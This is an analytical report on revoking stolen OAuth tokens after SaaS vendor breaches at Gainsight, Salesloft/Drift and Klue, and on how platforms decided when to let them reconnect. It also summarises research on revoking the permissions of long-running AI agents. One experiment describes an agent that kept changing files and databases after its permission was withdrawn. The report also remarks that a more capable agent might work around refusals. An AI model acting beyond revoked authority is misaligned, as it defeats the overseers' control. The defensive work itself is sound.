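An access token that hasn't expired is the most obvious way for access to continue after revocation. According to *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens CM0077*, guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, a Microsoft 365 access token lasts an hour by default and can't be revoked sooner. Services that recheck tokens in near real time are an exception, but a responder who doesn't know whether a stolen token supports those checks should assume it works for the full hour.

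A thief may also have used the token to log in somewhere else. When someone signs in to an app through Entra, the app issues its own session token, which Microsoft says Entra cannot directly revoke. The app might not send the user back to Entra until that session ends. Likewise, revoking the Gmail tokens stolen from Composio would not normally have ended the sessions the intruder opened with them in other internal systems. An administrator has to end such sessions in each system separately.

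Other grants for the same app are easy to overlook. If two administrators have each connected the integration to Salesforce, deleting one grant leaves the other in place, along with any grant in a sandbox, which may contain a recent copy of the real customer records.

An agent can also exchange its token for another, for example a narrower one to hand to a sub-agent. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a paper on whether language agents keep track of withdrawn permissions, notes that the OAuth standard for such exchanges does not require a lasting link between the old token and the new one. Whether revoking the first also cancels the second therefore depends on the platform. In Vault, HashiCorp's software for storing and issuing secrets, revoking a parent token normally cancels its child tokens, but an "orphan" token has no parent whose revocation would cancel it.

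Work already under way may not need a token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists queued messages, scheduled jobs, webhooks (standing instructions to notify an outside address when something happens) and operations that a service has prepared but not completed. The service may have checked the token when it accepted the job and may not check again before finishing it. Telling the agent to stop doesn't guarantee that the work will stop either, because in MCP and in A2A, a protocol for handing tasks from one agent to another, cancelling a task is only a request that the other side tries to carry out.

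### A test procedure

The vendor is best placed to test whether old tokens still work, because customers normally never see theirs. Before any breach, it should set up a test tenant on each platform, connect the integration there, and save the access and refresh tokens. After a theft, it should revoke these tokens by the same method as its customers' tokens. It can then try them without touching customer data.

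The test token has to resemble the stolen ones. On Entra, a field called `xms_cc` marks access tokens that support continuous access evaluation, according to Office 365 for IT Pros. If only the test token has this field, Entra may cut it off within minutes while the stolen tokens keep working for the rest of the hour.

The test has five steps, to repeat on every platform:

1. Call the platform with the test access token once a minute, starting before the revocation. Choose a harmless request, such as reading the account's own name, and continue until the platform refuses it. The token must have plenty of time left, or the refusal may only mean that it has expired.
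2. Try to exchange the test refresh token for a new access token, using the client's current secret.
3. List the remaining grants for the client ID in every tenant and sandbox. Each customer's administrator can do this for one company, and the platform for all of them.
4. Watch the request logs for the client ID over a period chosen in advance.
5. Record the time of the last accepted request and the first refused one, in UTC.

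An idle test token can give a false pass in the first step. The one-minute delay at PubNub, for example, affects tokens in active use, while an idle one may fail immediately. The vendor should also send a request to each service that holds data, because a platform's mail servers may refuse a token that its file servers still accept. The test covers only one tenant and would not reveal that the revocation script had failed for 12 of 700 customers, so the vendor also has to check the script's error log.

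Lodderstedt and colleagues forbid an app to use a token after the platform has confirmed its revocation, so testing a revoked token technically breaks their rule. The vendor should tell the platform about the test in advance, or the platform's security team may mistake the requests for the thief's.

A failed refresh is misleading if the platform rejected the client secret instead of the token. The OAuth standard specifies the error `invalid_client` for a problem with the app's credentials and `invalid_grant` for a problem with the refresh token. Only `invalid_grant` suggests that the revocation worked, and even then the thief may have a replacement token obtained earlier. If the refresh succeeds, the vendor has a new working token to revoke.

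The list of grants omits API keys and possibly tokens that an agent obtained by exchange. It also covers only the client IDs that somebody searched for.

Responders need to watch the logs for at least as long as an access token can last, and through at least one run of every scheduled job, which means a week for an integration that sends a report each Sunday. A lack of logged activity doesn't rule out a thief who is waiting. The thieves in the Klue incident left one tenant alone for about eleven hours. A refused request is better evidence than no requests because it shows that someone tried and failed, though not every log includes refusals.

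The two recorded times bracket the moment when the platform stopped accepting a token. If the test token worked at 14:03 and failed at 14:04, the cutoff is known to within a minute. If the only record is the integration's last request at 09:00, the token may have kept working for hours without anyone using it.

### Measuring refusals at the gateways

In *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, Liu and colleagues propose a stricter standard of proof and divide revocation into six stages. The table shows which stages were completed in the half of their Keycloak experiment where a receiver stored the warning but was blocked from passing it on.

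| Stage | What has happened | Blocked half |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | Yes |
| C1 | The sender has queued the warning | Yes |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the warning | Yes |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and stored it | Yes |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the refusal and sent a receipt | No receipts from four gateways |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during the observation period | No, 112 actions took effect |

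For a permission *e* and an observation period *W*, they count revocation as complete only when

*C0(e)* holds and, for every gateway *g*, both *C4(g, e)* and *C5(g, e, W)* hold.

Stages C1 to C3 show progress but do not enter the formula, because records up to C3 cannot show that revocation is complete. Two runs can have identical records up to that stage, yet in one every gateway refuses the agent's calls, while in the other a single gateway misses the warning and lets a call through. Anyone who sees only those records has to give the same answer for both runs, and "complete" would be wrong for the second.

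Liu and colleagues built a monitor that applies this rule. The operator first registers the gateways, the calls to watch and the observation period, and cannot change them afterwards. The monitor combines the gateways' receipts with separate records of what happened to the files and databases. It reports that revocation is complete for that period, partial, violated, or impossible to judge from the evidence, and a receipt that arrives late does not cancel a violation.

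The researchers tested the rule on eight prepared cases, only one of which was truly complete. Treating C3 as completion gave seven wrong answers, and treating C4 as completion gave five. The full rule gave none, which is unsurprising because they wrote both the cases and the monitor.

The researchers ran the main experiment 30 times on 16 rented machines in one Amazon cloud region, then 30 times on another 16, and got the same counts every time. They had fixed the list of calls and assigned each call to a gateway, so the repetitions show little beyond the reliability of the setup.

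In a smaller experiment, an AI agent running on OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini chose its own calls while working on ten file and database tasks. The researchers revoked its permission after its first call. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls in 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. When the revocation did not reach them, the agent made 344 calls and 145 changes to files or databases. Refusals apparently led it to give up sooner. The agent completed only 4 of 60 runs, counting those without a revocation, and a more capable agent might have tried harder to get around a refusal.

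Keycloak can also hold warnings for a receiver to collect. Collecting them worked in the tests, but it could not repair the blocked delivery, because Keycloak stops offering a warning once the receiver has acknowledged it. A platform that loses a warning after acknowledging it needs another way to notice the loss.

These experiments used real software, including Keycloak, the widely used policy engine OPA, and MCP servers. The researchers ran it on their own test machines, wrote the main gateways themselves, and tested no commercial platform such as Salesforce or Google Workspace. They compared ten ways of spreading a revocation using only simplified models.

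### Accounting for work handed to other agents

A gateway can refuse an agent's next call even if no one knows what the agent passed on earlier. Zhu and Wang address this with a condition they call *root-scoped quiescence*, where the "root" is the original permission, such as a customer's grant. The condition holds when every service that could act on the retired permission refuses new actions under it, and the services have accounted for everything relevant that they accepted earlier. Agents may keep working under a separate, valid permission. The condition does not mean that the task is finished or that anyone has undone its effects.

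Their procedure has five main steps:

1. A central ledger retires the permission, so that nobody can issue or extend authority under it. At the same moment it freezes a list of the services involved and the messages between them.
2. A coordinator finds all the tokens, tasks, scheduled jobs and queued messages that depend on the retired permission. A task with an alternative permission can switch to it through a fresh, recorded authorization. A task that needs both permissions has to stop.
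3. Each service sets up a fence, a point in its own log after which it refuses any action under the retired permission. It issues a receipt for each such action it had accepted but not yet closed.
4. The coordinator matches the messages. Each one must end in exactly one way, with a known service accepting it, a fence refusing it, or an enforced deadline expiring.
5. A verifier combines the services' signed reports into a verdict.

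In each service's log, every action accepted under the retired permission must come before the fence (*k < b*, where *k* is the action's position and *b* is the fence's). The procedure compares positions only within a single log, so the services' clocks need not agree.

The fourth step covers the case where two services each correctly report no remaining work while a message is still in transit between them. The set of messages sent must equal both the set frozen at the start and the set with a recorded ending.

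The verdict is "Quiescent" only if the evidence is complete. It is "Not-Quiescent" if any work is known to be live, and "Indeterminate" if evidence is missing or conflicting. Waiting longer cannot by itself change either of these two verdicts to "Quiescent".

Zhu and Wang prove that the procedure never wrongly reports "Quiescent", given nine assumptions. Two more assumptions guarantee that it eventually finishes. The most demanding are that the list of services is complete, that every task's record identifies the permission it depends on, and that each service can refuse the retired permission and list what it accepted. The ledger and the software that connects each service to it must also be uncompromised. These conditions are hard to meet after a break-in at a vendor, because the intruder may have changed the vendor's records of tasks and handoffs. The fences are more robust, because a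 platform with one refuses the old permission whether the vendor's agent or a thief presents it.

Zhu and Wang ran 17 prepared cases on a local ledger, without using any platform or making network requests. A separate program played the agent, and harmless records stood in for its actions. In two cases they only cancelled the task, and the ledger accepted a late action both times. In another they retired the permission without setting up a fence, and the late action still went through. With the fence, the ledger refused the late action in both cases, and again after a restart and when a process had started with an outdated copy of the ledger.

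All 17 results were as expected, and a separately written checker rejected 44 doctored records. This shows that the program follows its own rules. Zhu and Wang compare the method with token revocation only in theory, and they have not tested whether Salesforce or Google could provide the necessary evidence.

### A nightly export, revoked halfway

A vendor's agent exports a customer's records every night at 01:00 under one administrator's grant. Its access token expires at 02:00. The agent gives sub-agent A half the accounts and a copy of the token. It gives the other half to sub-agent B, which exchanges the token for a new one that expires at 02:10. At 01:20, B also asks the platform to prepare a large file of attachments and send it to the vendor's storage.

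The administrator deletes the grant at 01:30, and the platform confirms the deletion. When access ends depends on how the platform checks tokens. The times in the table exclude propagation delays and any allowance for inaccurate clocks.

| Time | Attempt | Platform checks for revocation on every request | Platform uses self-contained tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:35 | The main agent reads records | Fails | Succeeds |
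| 01:40 | A reads records with the copied token | Fails | Succeeds |
| 01:45 | B reads records with the exchanged token | Fails only if the platform linked the two tokens | Succeeds |
| 01:50 | The platform sends the file that B requested | Succeeds unless the platform rechecks the grant | Succeeds unless the platform rechecks the grant |
| 02:00 | The main agent tries to refresh its token | Fails | Fails |
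| 02:05 | A reads more records | Fails | Fails |
| 02:05 | B reads more records | Fails only if the platform linked the two tokens | Succeeds |
| 02:15 | B reads more records | Fails | Fails |

On the first kind of platform, B could have kept reading records for another 35 minutes after the main agent's call failed at 01:35, even though an administrator who saw that failure might reasonably conclude that the export had stopped.

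To establish that all the work has stopped, the customer needs evidence from both the platform and the vendor:

- refusals of the main agent's access token, its refresh token and B's exchanged token (A's token is only a copy);
- the platform's record of the attachment job, showing either that someone cancelled it or when and where the file went;
- the vendor's record of both handoffs, with an ending for each;
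- logs with no accepted request after 02:10, under the vendor's client ID or any other that B used for the exchange;
- a failed or cancelled run at 01:00 the next night.

The next night's run matters because the vendor's scheduler may still be active. If a second administrator also connected the integration, the scheduler might use that grant to complete the whole export.

Zhu and Wang's verdict would be "Not-Quiescent" while B's token was known to work. After 02:10 it would depend on the vendor's records, because B could have exchanged its token again at 02:09 for one that lasts until morning. If the vendor cannot rule this out, the verdict is "Indeterminate", and the customer should treat B as still active, cancel any unfinished export on the platform, and block every client ID that took part in that night's export.

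## Deciding when a compromised integration may reconnect

Once the stolen tokens stop working, the platform has to decide when to let the vendor hold new ones. If it allows this too early, customers may put new tokens into a store that an intruder can still read, as some of Drift's customers may have done in August 2025. Waiting too long leaves customers without a service they pay for.

No platform in the main cases has published its full requirements for reconnection. Judging by the notices and the investigators' summaries, the decision depends on five questions. The table gives the answers that Clari/Salesloft, Gainsight and Klue have published.

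| Question | Salesloft's main product | Gainsight's main product | Klue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the intruder out? | Mandiant's findings supported containment | Mandiant found no active intruder in the logs | CrowdStrike found no sign of the intruder after 12 June 2026 |
| Is the cause known? | Partly: the intruder used Salesloft's GitHub account, but Salesloft has not said how they got into it | No | Partly: the intruder used a GitHub token, but CrowdStrike could not tell how they got it |
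| Has the vendor replaced its credentials? | Yes, and Mandiant validated the work | Yes for Salesforce, Amazon S3 and Snowflake; some old keys for other services remained into 2026 | Yes for OAuth, by Klue's account; it also banned personal access tokens on GitHub |
| Is the affected product separate from the rest? | Yes, Mandiant verified the separation from Drift | Yes, CrowdStrike confirmed that five other products ran separately | CrowdStrike saw no access outside the integration service |
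| Who has checked? | Mandiant, which Salesloft hired | Mandiant and CrowdStrike, which Gainsight hired | CrowdStrike, which Klue hired |

In practice, Salesforce has not insisted on a full explanation of the cause before letting a vendor reconnect. It let two of the three vendors reconnect, though none has published a complete account. Several days after Salesforce had restored Salesloft's main product, Salesloft wrote that it was still working to confirm the root cause of the Drift breach.

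Knowing the cause still helps, because an investigator can check that the repair addresses it. The intruder at Salesloft had used personal access tokens for GitHub, and Salesloft eliminated them as an entry point, according to Mandiant's final summary. Gainsight had no known entry point to close, so Mandiant could verify only general precautions there, such as enforcing multi-factor login, deleting unused keys and alerting on AWS keys used over Tor.

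A platform can be satisfied that its own credentials have been replaced while other credentials in the same store are still old. In January 2026, Krempges told some Gainsight customers to replace their keys for services such as BigQuery, ServiceNow and Databricks. From 13 February, Gainsight would disable any keys that had not been changed recently. It planned to replace the keys for Jira and several other services itself on 17 February, nearly ten weeks after Salesforce had approved the reconnection. Gainsight described the work as preventive, and nobody has reported misuse of these keys. But if the thief had copied other keys along with the Salesforce tokens, some of them could have stayed usable until then.

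### How Gainsight got its connections back

Salesforce cut off Gainsight late on 19 November 2025 Pacific time (20 November UTC). Gainsight hired Mandiant the next day to investigate its main product, and CrowdStrike to investigate the others. CrowdStrike reached its conclusions on 4 December and Mandiant on 5 December.

By 8 December Gainsight had given both sets of findings to Salesforce. According to its status log, Gainsight published them that evening, and Salesforce approved the main product's reconnection on 10 December, within two days of Gainsight's announcement that it had shared the results. The investigation therefore took about 15 of the 20 days.

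Salesforce gave this approval before Gainsight's new managed package had passed AppExchange's security review, so passing the review was evidently not a condition for reconnecting. Gainsight was asking customers to install the package, an add-on that runs inside the customer's Salesforce tenant. Customers who installed it before it passed on 12 December saw a warning.

The table shows the number of days from each cutoff until customers could reconnect, using UTC dates where the status log gives them. It doesn't show when service returned, because customers then had to reauthorize their connections.

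| Connection to Gainsight | Cut off | Reconnection allowed | Days offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, main product | 20 November | 10 December | 20 |
| Salesforce, Skilljar | 20 November | 11 December | 21 |
| Salesforce, Customer Communities | 20 November | 13 December | 23 |
| Salesforce, Northpass | 20 November | 27 December | 37 |
| Salesforce, PX | By 26 November | 27 December | At least 31 |
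| Slack, main product's apps | Not published | 18 December | 28, if Slack acted when Salesforce did |
| HubSpot | 20 November | 18 December | 28 |
| Gong | By 22 November | 19 December | About 27 or more |
| Zendesk | By 21 November | 24 or 25 December | At least 33 |
| Google, clients used for sign-in | By 26 November | No public date | Unknown |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The one for Customer Communities comes from IsDown (2025), a site that copies other companies' status pages, and Krempges announced on 27 December that customers could "now begin" reconnecting that product and Skilljar. Customers may have used an older connection before then, since the announcement concerned new packages. The table omits Staircase because Gainsight released a new connector for it on 22 December but said that customers' existing connections already worked. Gainsight reported on 7 January 2026 that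 all its packages were approved and listed on AppExchange.

At Zendesk, only the newer of Gainsight's two connectors came back. Gainsight had retired the older one, and the panel that shows Gainsight data inside Zendesk was still off.

Gainsight's products did not return to Salesforce in order of risk. The main product returned first, although the stolen tokens belonged to it. CrowdStrike had found nothing wrong with PX, but on 11 December Gainsight (2025) was still advising customers not to try reconnecting it to Salesforce. Neither company has explained the order, but Salesforce may have needed to review each package separately, or both companies may have given priority to the product with the most customers.

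### What the investigators concluded

In its published conclusion about Gainsight's main product, Customer Success, Mandiant said it "identified no evidence in Gainsight logs of an active threat actor". According to Gainsight's summary of the CrowdStrike investigation, CrowdStrike's findings support the view that the other products "were not impacted by the activity identified in the Gainsight Customer Success environment". That wording could suggest that someone had found an intruder inside Customer Success, which Mandiant had not, but it probably refers to the use of that product's tokens on Salesforce.

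CrowdStrike's conclusion rests on facts it could check directly. The other products used separate cloud accounts and code repositories, and shared no login system with the main product. The only technical link it found was a job that let the main product read files from a Skilljar storage area. CrowdStrike confirmed that the job's keys were read-only and found no secrets in the files, but Gainsight still replaced the keys.

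Mandiant's conclusion is harder to interpret, because a clean log is good evidence only if an intrusion would have shown up in it. Suppose that before the search, the chance of an intrusion is *q*, and that the logs would reveal a real one with probability *d*. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance of an intrusion is

*q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)*

If *q* is 50% and the logs would reveal nine in ten intrusions, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 9%. If the logs would reveal only half, the chance falls to 33%. If they do not cover the period at all, *d* is zero and the chance stays at 50%.

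Gainsight's year of logs was therefore fairly good evidence that no intruder was in the main product's systems in late 2025, though gaps in the logging would weaken it. The logs didn't go back to 2023, when someone probably copied the leaked tokens.

Parameswaran, Gainsight's chief technology officer, writes that because nobody could identify where the tokens came from, the company proceeded as if they had come from its own systems. This was the right assumption for planning the repair, because it gave the company a reason to replace everything the thief might have copied. But he also writes that "the platform is secure", a stronger claim than any in Mandiant's published summary.

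On the published evidence, Salesforce took a reasonable risk when it let Gainsight reconnect without knowing how the tokens had leaked. Salesforce had revoked all the old tokens, so the leaked file was useless wherever it came from. The remaining danger was that the same unknown weakness would leak the new ones. Gainsight responded by making tokens expire sooner and limiting where they could be used. With short-lived tokens, a copy made in 2023 would have been useless in 2025. Short-lived tokens offer much less protection against an intruder who can read the token store continuously, so the decision depended heavily on Mandiant's finding that no intruder was active.

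### Google's three conditions

Krempges reported that Google required Gainsight to revoke its OAuth tokens, rotate all its client secrets and complete a CASA Tier 3 assessment before its OAuth clients could be reinstated. Revoking the tokens and rotating the secrets makes stolen Google credentials useless if Gainsight also disables the old secrets.

The Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA) tests an app against a fixed list of security requirements. It belongs to the App Defense Alliance, an industry group that Google helped found, and is based on the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a public checklist for web software. The lower tiers rely more on the developer's own answers and scans. At Tier 3, an authorized laboratory tests the app, the systems it runs on and the storage for users' data. Google commonly requires CASA for apps that request access to its most sensitive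 data, such as the contents of Gmail messages.

A CASA laboratory looks for weaknesses that an intruder could use, rather than for traces of an intruder, as a forensic team does. Its assessment is especially useful when the cause of a breach is unknown, because it may find the weakness without evidence that anyone exploited it. But an app can pass while a thief still holds a copy of its tokens, so the assessment cannot replace the first two conditions. It also cannot replace a search for an intruder, which Krempges did not list as a condition.

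Gainsight still listed completing the CASA assessment as longer-term work when Parameswaran wrote his article, after Salesforce had reconnected the company. Neither Google nor Gainsight appears to have announced that the disabled clients had been restored. But on 1 December Krempges explained how users could reauthorize Gainsight's Google Calendar connection. Google may not have disabled the calendar's client, or may have restored it before the assessment was complete.

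### Why Salesloft returned and Drift did not

Salesforce restored Salesloft's main product the day after Salesloft published Mandiant's finding that the product was separate from Drift. In its notice of 7 September 2025, Salesforce based the decision on security measures "independently validated by Mandiant". Three months later, Gainsight's chief executive, Ganapathi, used almost the same words in *Salesforce Re-Enables Gainsight Connections*, crediting measures that Mandiant and CrowdStrike had independently validated. Independent validation by an outside security firm is the closest thing to a public standard for reconnecting to Salesforce.

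Drift seems to have met that standard by 30 September, when Mandiant finished its investigation after verifying the repairs. Mandiant also learned more about the cause of Drift's compromise than about the cause of Gainsight's. But Salesforce has never publicly announced that Drift may reconnect.

One likely reason is that Mandiant had found an intruder in Drift's systems but not in Gainsight's. A platform might reasonably demand more from a vendor with a confirmed break-in. Salesloft may also have stopped pressing to reconnect, since it announced the following March that it would retire Drift. Outsiders can't tell whether Salesforce refused, never received a request, or agreed without announcing it.

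The "Resolved" label on Salesforce's Drift advisory is not much help in deciding when to reconnect Drift either. Salesforce closed the advisory on 17 June 2026, about two and a half hours after posting its notice about Klue, so it seems to have been tidying its list of advisories rather than making a decision about Drift.

### Klue's status

The public record does not show that Salesforce has let Klue reconnect. Salesforce disabled the Battlecards app "until further notice" on 17 June 2026 and now lists that notice as "Resolved", with an end date of 17 July. But the record shows no edits to the notice after Salesforce posted it, so Salesforce seems to have set the end date in advance, and the label probably changed automatically when the date passed. By late August Salesforce had added no update about restoring the app.

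CrowdStrike completed its investigation on 30 June. Klue published a summary afterwards, in which it described itself as still "focused on safely restoring integrations" but did not list any that had been restored.

Several parties have to restore access before all of Klue's connections work again. According to FINRA, Salesforce and Gong disabled Battlecards themselves, while Klue switched off its integrations with other platforms. CRN reported that two customers also acted on their own. The security company Tanium blocked Klue's OAuth integration, and Jamf, which makes software for managing Apple devices, disabled it in its Salesforce tenant. Even if Salesforce lifted its block, Tanium and Jamf would stay disconnected until their own administrators reversed those decisions.

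### Should platforms publish their criteria?

Vendors and customers can reasonably complain that they don't know what a platform requires. Salesforce's public explanation for restoring Salesloft amounts to one sentence and does not explain why Drift remained off. Google's conditions are public only because Gainsight posted them. If a vendor learns a week into an outage that it needs a laboratory assessment, it books the assessment a week later than it could have.

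A platform could publish its conditions for reconnecting and keep the right to refuse a vendor that met them all but still raised serious doubts. Google's terms already let it end a developer's access for any reason. No two breaches are alike, which is a reason to keep the list of conditions short and general. Telling vendors that they must replace their secrets and hire an outside investigator would give an intruder very little help.

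### Can an assessor be independent if the vendor pays?

Salesloft, Gainsight and Klue each hired the firms that judged whether their systems were safe, and published the results on their own websites. CrowdStrike, which assessed Klue, also installed its Falcon monitoring product there and now uses it to watch Klue's systems, so the two companies have a continuing relationship. The assurance that investigators had "no constraints" on their scope comes from Gainsight and Klue themselves.

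The arrangement has practical advantages. The vendor controls access to its own systems and needs expert help within hours, long before a platform could appoint an investigator. Large forensic firms also have reputations to protect with the platforms and other victims. Their findings have not always favored the client. Mandiant dated the end of the Salesloft intrusion to 5 September 2025, which made Salesloft's earlier requests to reconnect look premature. CrowdStrike reported that it could not explain how the intruder got Klue's GitHub token.

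These examples make it unlikely that the firms simply wrote what their clients wanted. The greater weakness is that the public can check so little. In its summary for Gainsight, Mandiant lists the repairs it verified, but not which logs it searched, how complete they were or how it tested for an intruder. It also confirms sensible repairs, such as "Delete Unused Access Keys", without explaining how much safer they made the system.

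Platforms may see more than this. Gainsight said it was sharing Mandiant's report and further context about the investigation with HubSpot, Gong and Zendesk. A platform that doesn't hire its own investigator could still reduce the conflict of interest by agreeing on the questions with the vendor's assessor at the start and receiving the full answers directly. Salesloft's instructions to Mandiant are a useful model because they included verifying the separation between Salesloft's two products, which Salesforce needed to know about before restoring one without the other.

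### Does every platform need its own review?

HubSpot, Gong and Zendesk each decided separately when to allow reconnection, and their customers could reconnect 8 to 15 days after Salesforce customers could. Gainsight had reported no suspicious activity involving HubSpot when HubSpot withdrew the app. Even Slack, which Salesforce owns, took a week longer than Salesforce to restore the main product's apps.

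Some repetition between platforms' reviews is justified. Mandiant confirmed that Gainsight had replaced the credentials for Salesforce, S3 and Snowflake. Its summary does not mention HubSpot, Gong or Zendesk, so those companies could not treat Salesforce's approval as proof that their own tokens were safe. A platform also has to consider what the app can do there, since an integration that only reads call recordings poses a different risk from one that can change customer records.

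However, all four platforms need to know whether an intruder is still in the vendor's systems, and they don't each need to investigate that separately. They could all receive the assessor's report on the same day, and each could then check only its own tokens, client secrets and logs. Gainsight told customers on 5 December that it expected the other connectors to return after Salesforce's, which suggests that at least part of the process ran in sequence.

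Relying on one report is risky because a mistake in it could lead every platform to reconnect a vendor that still had an intruder. Reconnecting the platforms a few days apart would limit the damage only if somebody watched the first platform's logs for misuse during that time and told the others what they found. No published account shows that anyone did this for Gainsight.

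## Reissuing customers' grants

After Salesforce approved Gainsight's reconnection on 10 December 2025, someone with authority in each tenant had to consent again before customer data could move. Salesforce had revoked the old tokens, and OAuth has no request that restores a revoked token, so the approval only allowed new grants.

Customers also had to consent separately on each platform, so a company that used Gainsight with Salesforce, HubSpot, Gong and Zendesk had to authorize four connections, each on a different date in December. An administrator could authorize each of these connections for the whole company, but Krempges told customers that each Google Calendar user had to reauthorize their own account.

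Gainsight's dashboards could reappear inside Salesforce before anyone reauthorized anything, because a separate package displays them. An administrator who saw them might have assumed that the data connection was working too.

### Reconnecting Gainsight to Salesforce

The work involves the customer's Gainsight administrator, its Salesforce administrator and the "OAuth user", the Salesforce account through which Gainsight reads and writes data. Gainsight's instructions come to four steps:

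1. **Allow the app.** The Salesforce administrator installs Gainsight's new package, choosing the US or EU version to match the customer's data centre. If the company needs time to review the package, the administrator can instead give the OAuth user a permission called "Approve Uninstalled Connected Apps".
2. **Reauthorize.** Someone opens the connectors page in Gainsight, logs in to Salesforce as the OAuth user and approves the connection.
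3. **Check access.** The administrators confirm that the OAuth user can reach every type of record, and every field, that Gainsight's jobs need.
4. **Restart jobs.** Gainsight promised to restart jobs that had stopped after repeated errors, and administrators could restart any that it missed. The jobs' filters and settings were still in place.

An administrator logged in to several Salesforce tenants can easily authorize the wrong one. Brown (2025), in *Gainsight PX Salesforce Integration Restoration Guide*, recommends using a private browser window to avoid this. She also advises manually starting a sync right after reauthorizing, so that any failure shows up while both administrators are still available.

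Reconnecting Customer Communities, Gainsight's product for running online forums, was more disruptive. Customers had to uninstall the Salesforce connection in Gainsight and reinstall it, which erased their settings there. Brown (2025) told them in *Communities Salesforce Integration Restoration Guide* to take screenshots first. One customer stopped before uninstalling, afraid of losing more than four years of data and everything built on it. Brown replied two days later that the records in Salesforce would survive. A Gainsight product manager later told another customer to leave the package inside Salesforce alone.

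Customers who had blocked the app themselves during the breach also had to unblock it, or Salesforce would refuse the new authorization.

### What the extra permission guards against

The permission is an exception to Salesforce's September 2025 restriction on apps that nobody has installed in a tenant. Salesforce announced the restriction during a wave of social-engineering attacks on its customers, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. An attacker might persuade an employee to approve a malicious app that looks like a familiar tool. Under the restriction, an ordinary employee's approval is no longer enough to authorize an uninstalled app.

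Users who had already authorized an app were largely exempt from the September restriction, which is probably why Gainsight's connections kept working. When Salesforce revoked the tokens in November, those users had to authorize the app again and could run into the restriction for the first time.

The "Approve Uninstalled Connected Apps" permission lifts the restriction for one user, but it covers every uninstalled app, not only Gainsight's. Salesforce advises granting it sparingly. A company that used it to reconnect quickly should install the package once its review is complete, then remove the permission and check that the connection still works.

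Cirrus Insight, which makes sales software for Salesforce users, notes that the standard System Administrator profile receives the permission automatically, while custom profiles do not. Reconnecting with an administrator's login would therefore work at once, but it would give the vendor a token with an administrator's access.

### Repairing the data

Salesloft and Salesforce may hold different data by the time they reconnect. For example, a salesperson might correct a buyer's phone number in Salesloft during the outage while a colleague enters a different number in Salesforce. If the sync then copies one system's data over the other's, it may erase the correct number.

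Salesloft reconciled data one customer at a time to prevent such errors, and ran a webinar on the work, *Restoring Your Salesforce Sync*. Going one at a time protected the data but made customers wait their turn. On 8 September 2025, the day after Salesforce restored the connection, one customer's administrator was still working on syncing, contact records and activities, and asked other users in *SalesLoft SalesForce Integration Restored* (2025) how to audit the data for gaps.

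**Missed events.** Some products can identify and send the data missed during a disconnection. Skilljar, Gainsight's customer-training product, finds the date of the last successful sync and sends everything created or changed since then. According to Gainsight's *Salesforce: Reconnecting and Self-Service Backfill*, the button for this appears only within 21 days of a disconnection, after which customers must ask support. Gainsight's December instructions do not mention this limit, so Gainsight may have added it later. If the limit had applied then, the 21 days would have ended within hours of when Skilljar's customers could reconnect.

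Customers of Northpass, another of its training products, had to do more of the work themselves. They could export their enrolment records and load them into Salesforce, but the export contained the full history, including records Salesforce already had. Brown (2026), in *CE+Salesforce Integration Reconnection Guide*, told customers to delete those records from the export before importing the rest. Skipping that step could have created duplicates.

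An outage can leave a queue of automated emails that rely on outdated records. For example, a customer who renewed a contract during the outage might receive a warning that it is about to expire. On 9 December, the day before Salesforce's approval, Gainsight switched off the sync that adds people from Salesforce to its automated email programmes. This was a sensible default, because a late email is easier to correct than a wrong one. Each administrator could turn the sync back on after reviewing the programme.

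Restoring missing data can also trigger automation. Reynolds (2016), in *Changes to Marketo Salesforce Sync*, warned users of the marketing software Marketo that Salesforce treats values restored in bulk as ordinary changes, which can start workflows and other apps. Customers should therefore pause any automation that contacts people or creates tasks until they have loaded and checked the missing data.

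Load rises when many customers reconnect at about the same time, each with a backlog. After Gong's connection returned on 19 December, Gainsight cut call syncs to two a day, at midnight and noon UTC, to reduce failures from old data and heavy new traffic. If each sync still covered only four hours, two syncs would cover just eight hours of each day, so Gainsight presumably lengthened that period, although there is no mention of this in its notice.

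### What went wrong after reconnection

On 18 December, some Gainsight customers found that the connector could no longer read certain Salesforce records or fields, which could make their jobs fail. The cause was an incorrect connector address that Gainsight had stored for a small number of customers after they reauthorized. Gainsight fixed it the same day. The failure looked like a permissions problem, but giving the OAuth user wider permissions would not have fixed it and would have left the integration with more access than it needed.

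Salesforce's 30-day limit on authorizations, which Gainsight discovered in January 2026, caused longer-lasting problems. The 30 days began when a customer gave consent, so customers who had reconnected on 10 December would have lost their connection again on 9 January. Gainsight published an explanation on 12 January, so the first customers to be disconnected may have had no warning.

According to a reply on Gainsight's community site, one customer's Salesforce team planned to renew the authorization every four weeks but found it could not do so until the old one expired. The team had to wait for the connection to break each month, and the Gainsight administrators needed colleagues' help to repair it.

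Gainsight assured customers that they would not lose any data by reauthorizing. A customer who used Customer Communities pointed out that nothing reached Salesforce while the connection was down, and that the product had never filled such gaps automatically. He also complained that subscribers received no alert when Gainsight edited its main post, so an administrator could spend hours investigating a fault that Gainsight had already explained. Gainsight replied that it announced each edit on its status page, but he had not known about those announcements because he did not use the main product.

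Salesforce removed the limit by 26 January. A fixed limit does make old stolen tokens useless, but the connector regularly replaced its refresh tokens, which should already have provided most of that protection. A monthly outage was a lot of disruption for the extra safety.

The deadline for replacing old keys to other services also slipped, from 19 January to 13 February. The extension gave customers 25 more days, but any stolen key among them would have stayed usable for up to 25 days longer. Customers with an older version of the package that displays Gainsight inside Salesforce also had to replace it by 13 February, so some had to do a second installation two months after the first.

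### An estimate of the labour

Brown allows about 45 minutes to reconnect Northpass to Salesforce and fill in the missing data. Suppose a vendor has 700 customers, each of which must spend that long on each of three platforms:

*700 × 3 × 0.75 hours = 1,575 hours*

This is about 39 weeks of full-time work for one person, although the customers would share it. The total depends heavily on the assumptions. The lowest figure in the table uses the time per platform from *Skilljar + Salesforce Reconnection Guide* (Brown, 2025), which gives 10 to 15 minutes for reconnecting.

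| Assumption | Total for 700 customers |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes per platform, without data repair | 525 hours |
| 45 minutes per platform | 1,575 hours |
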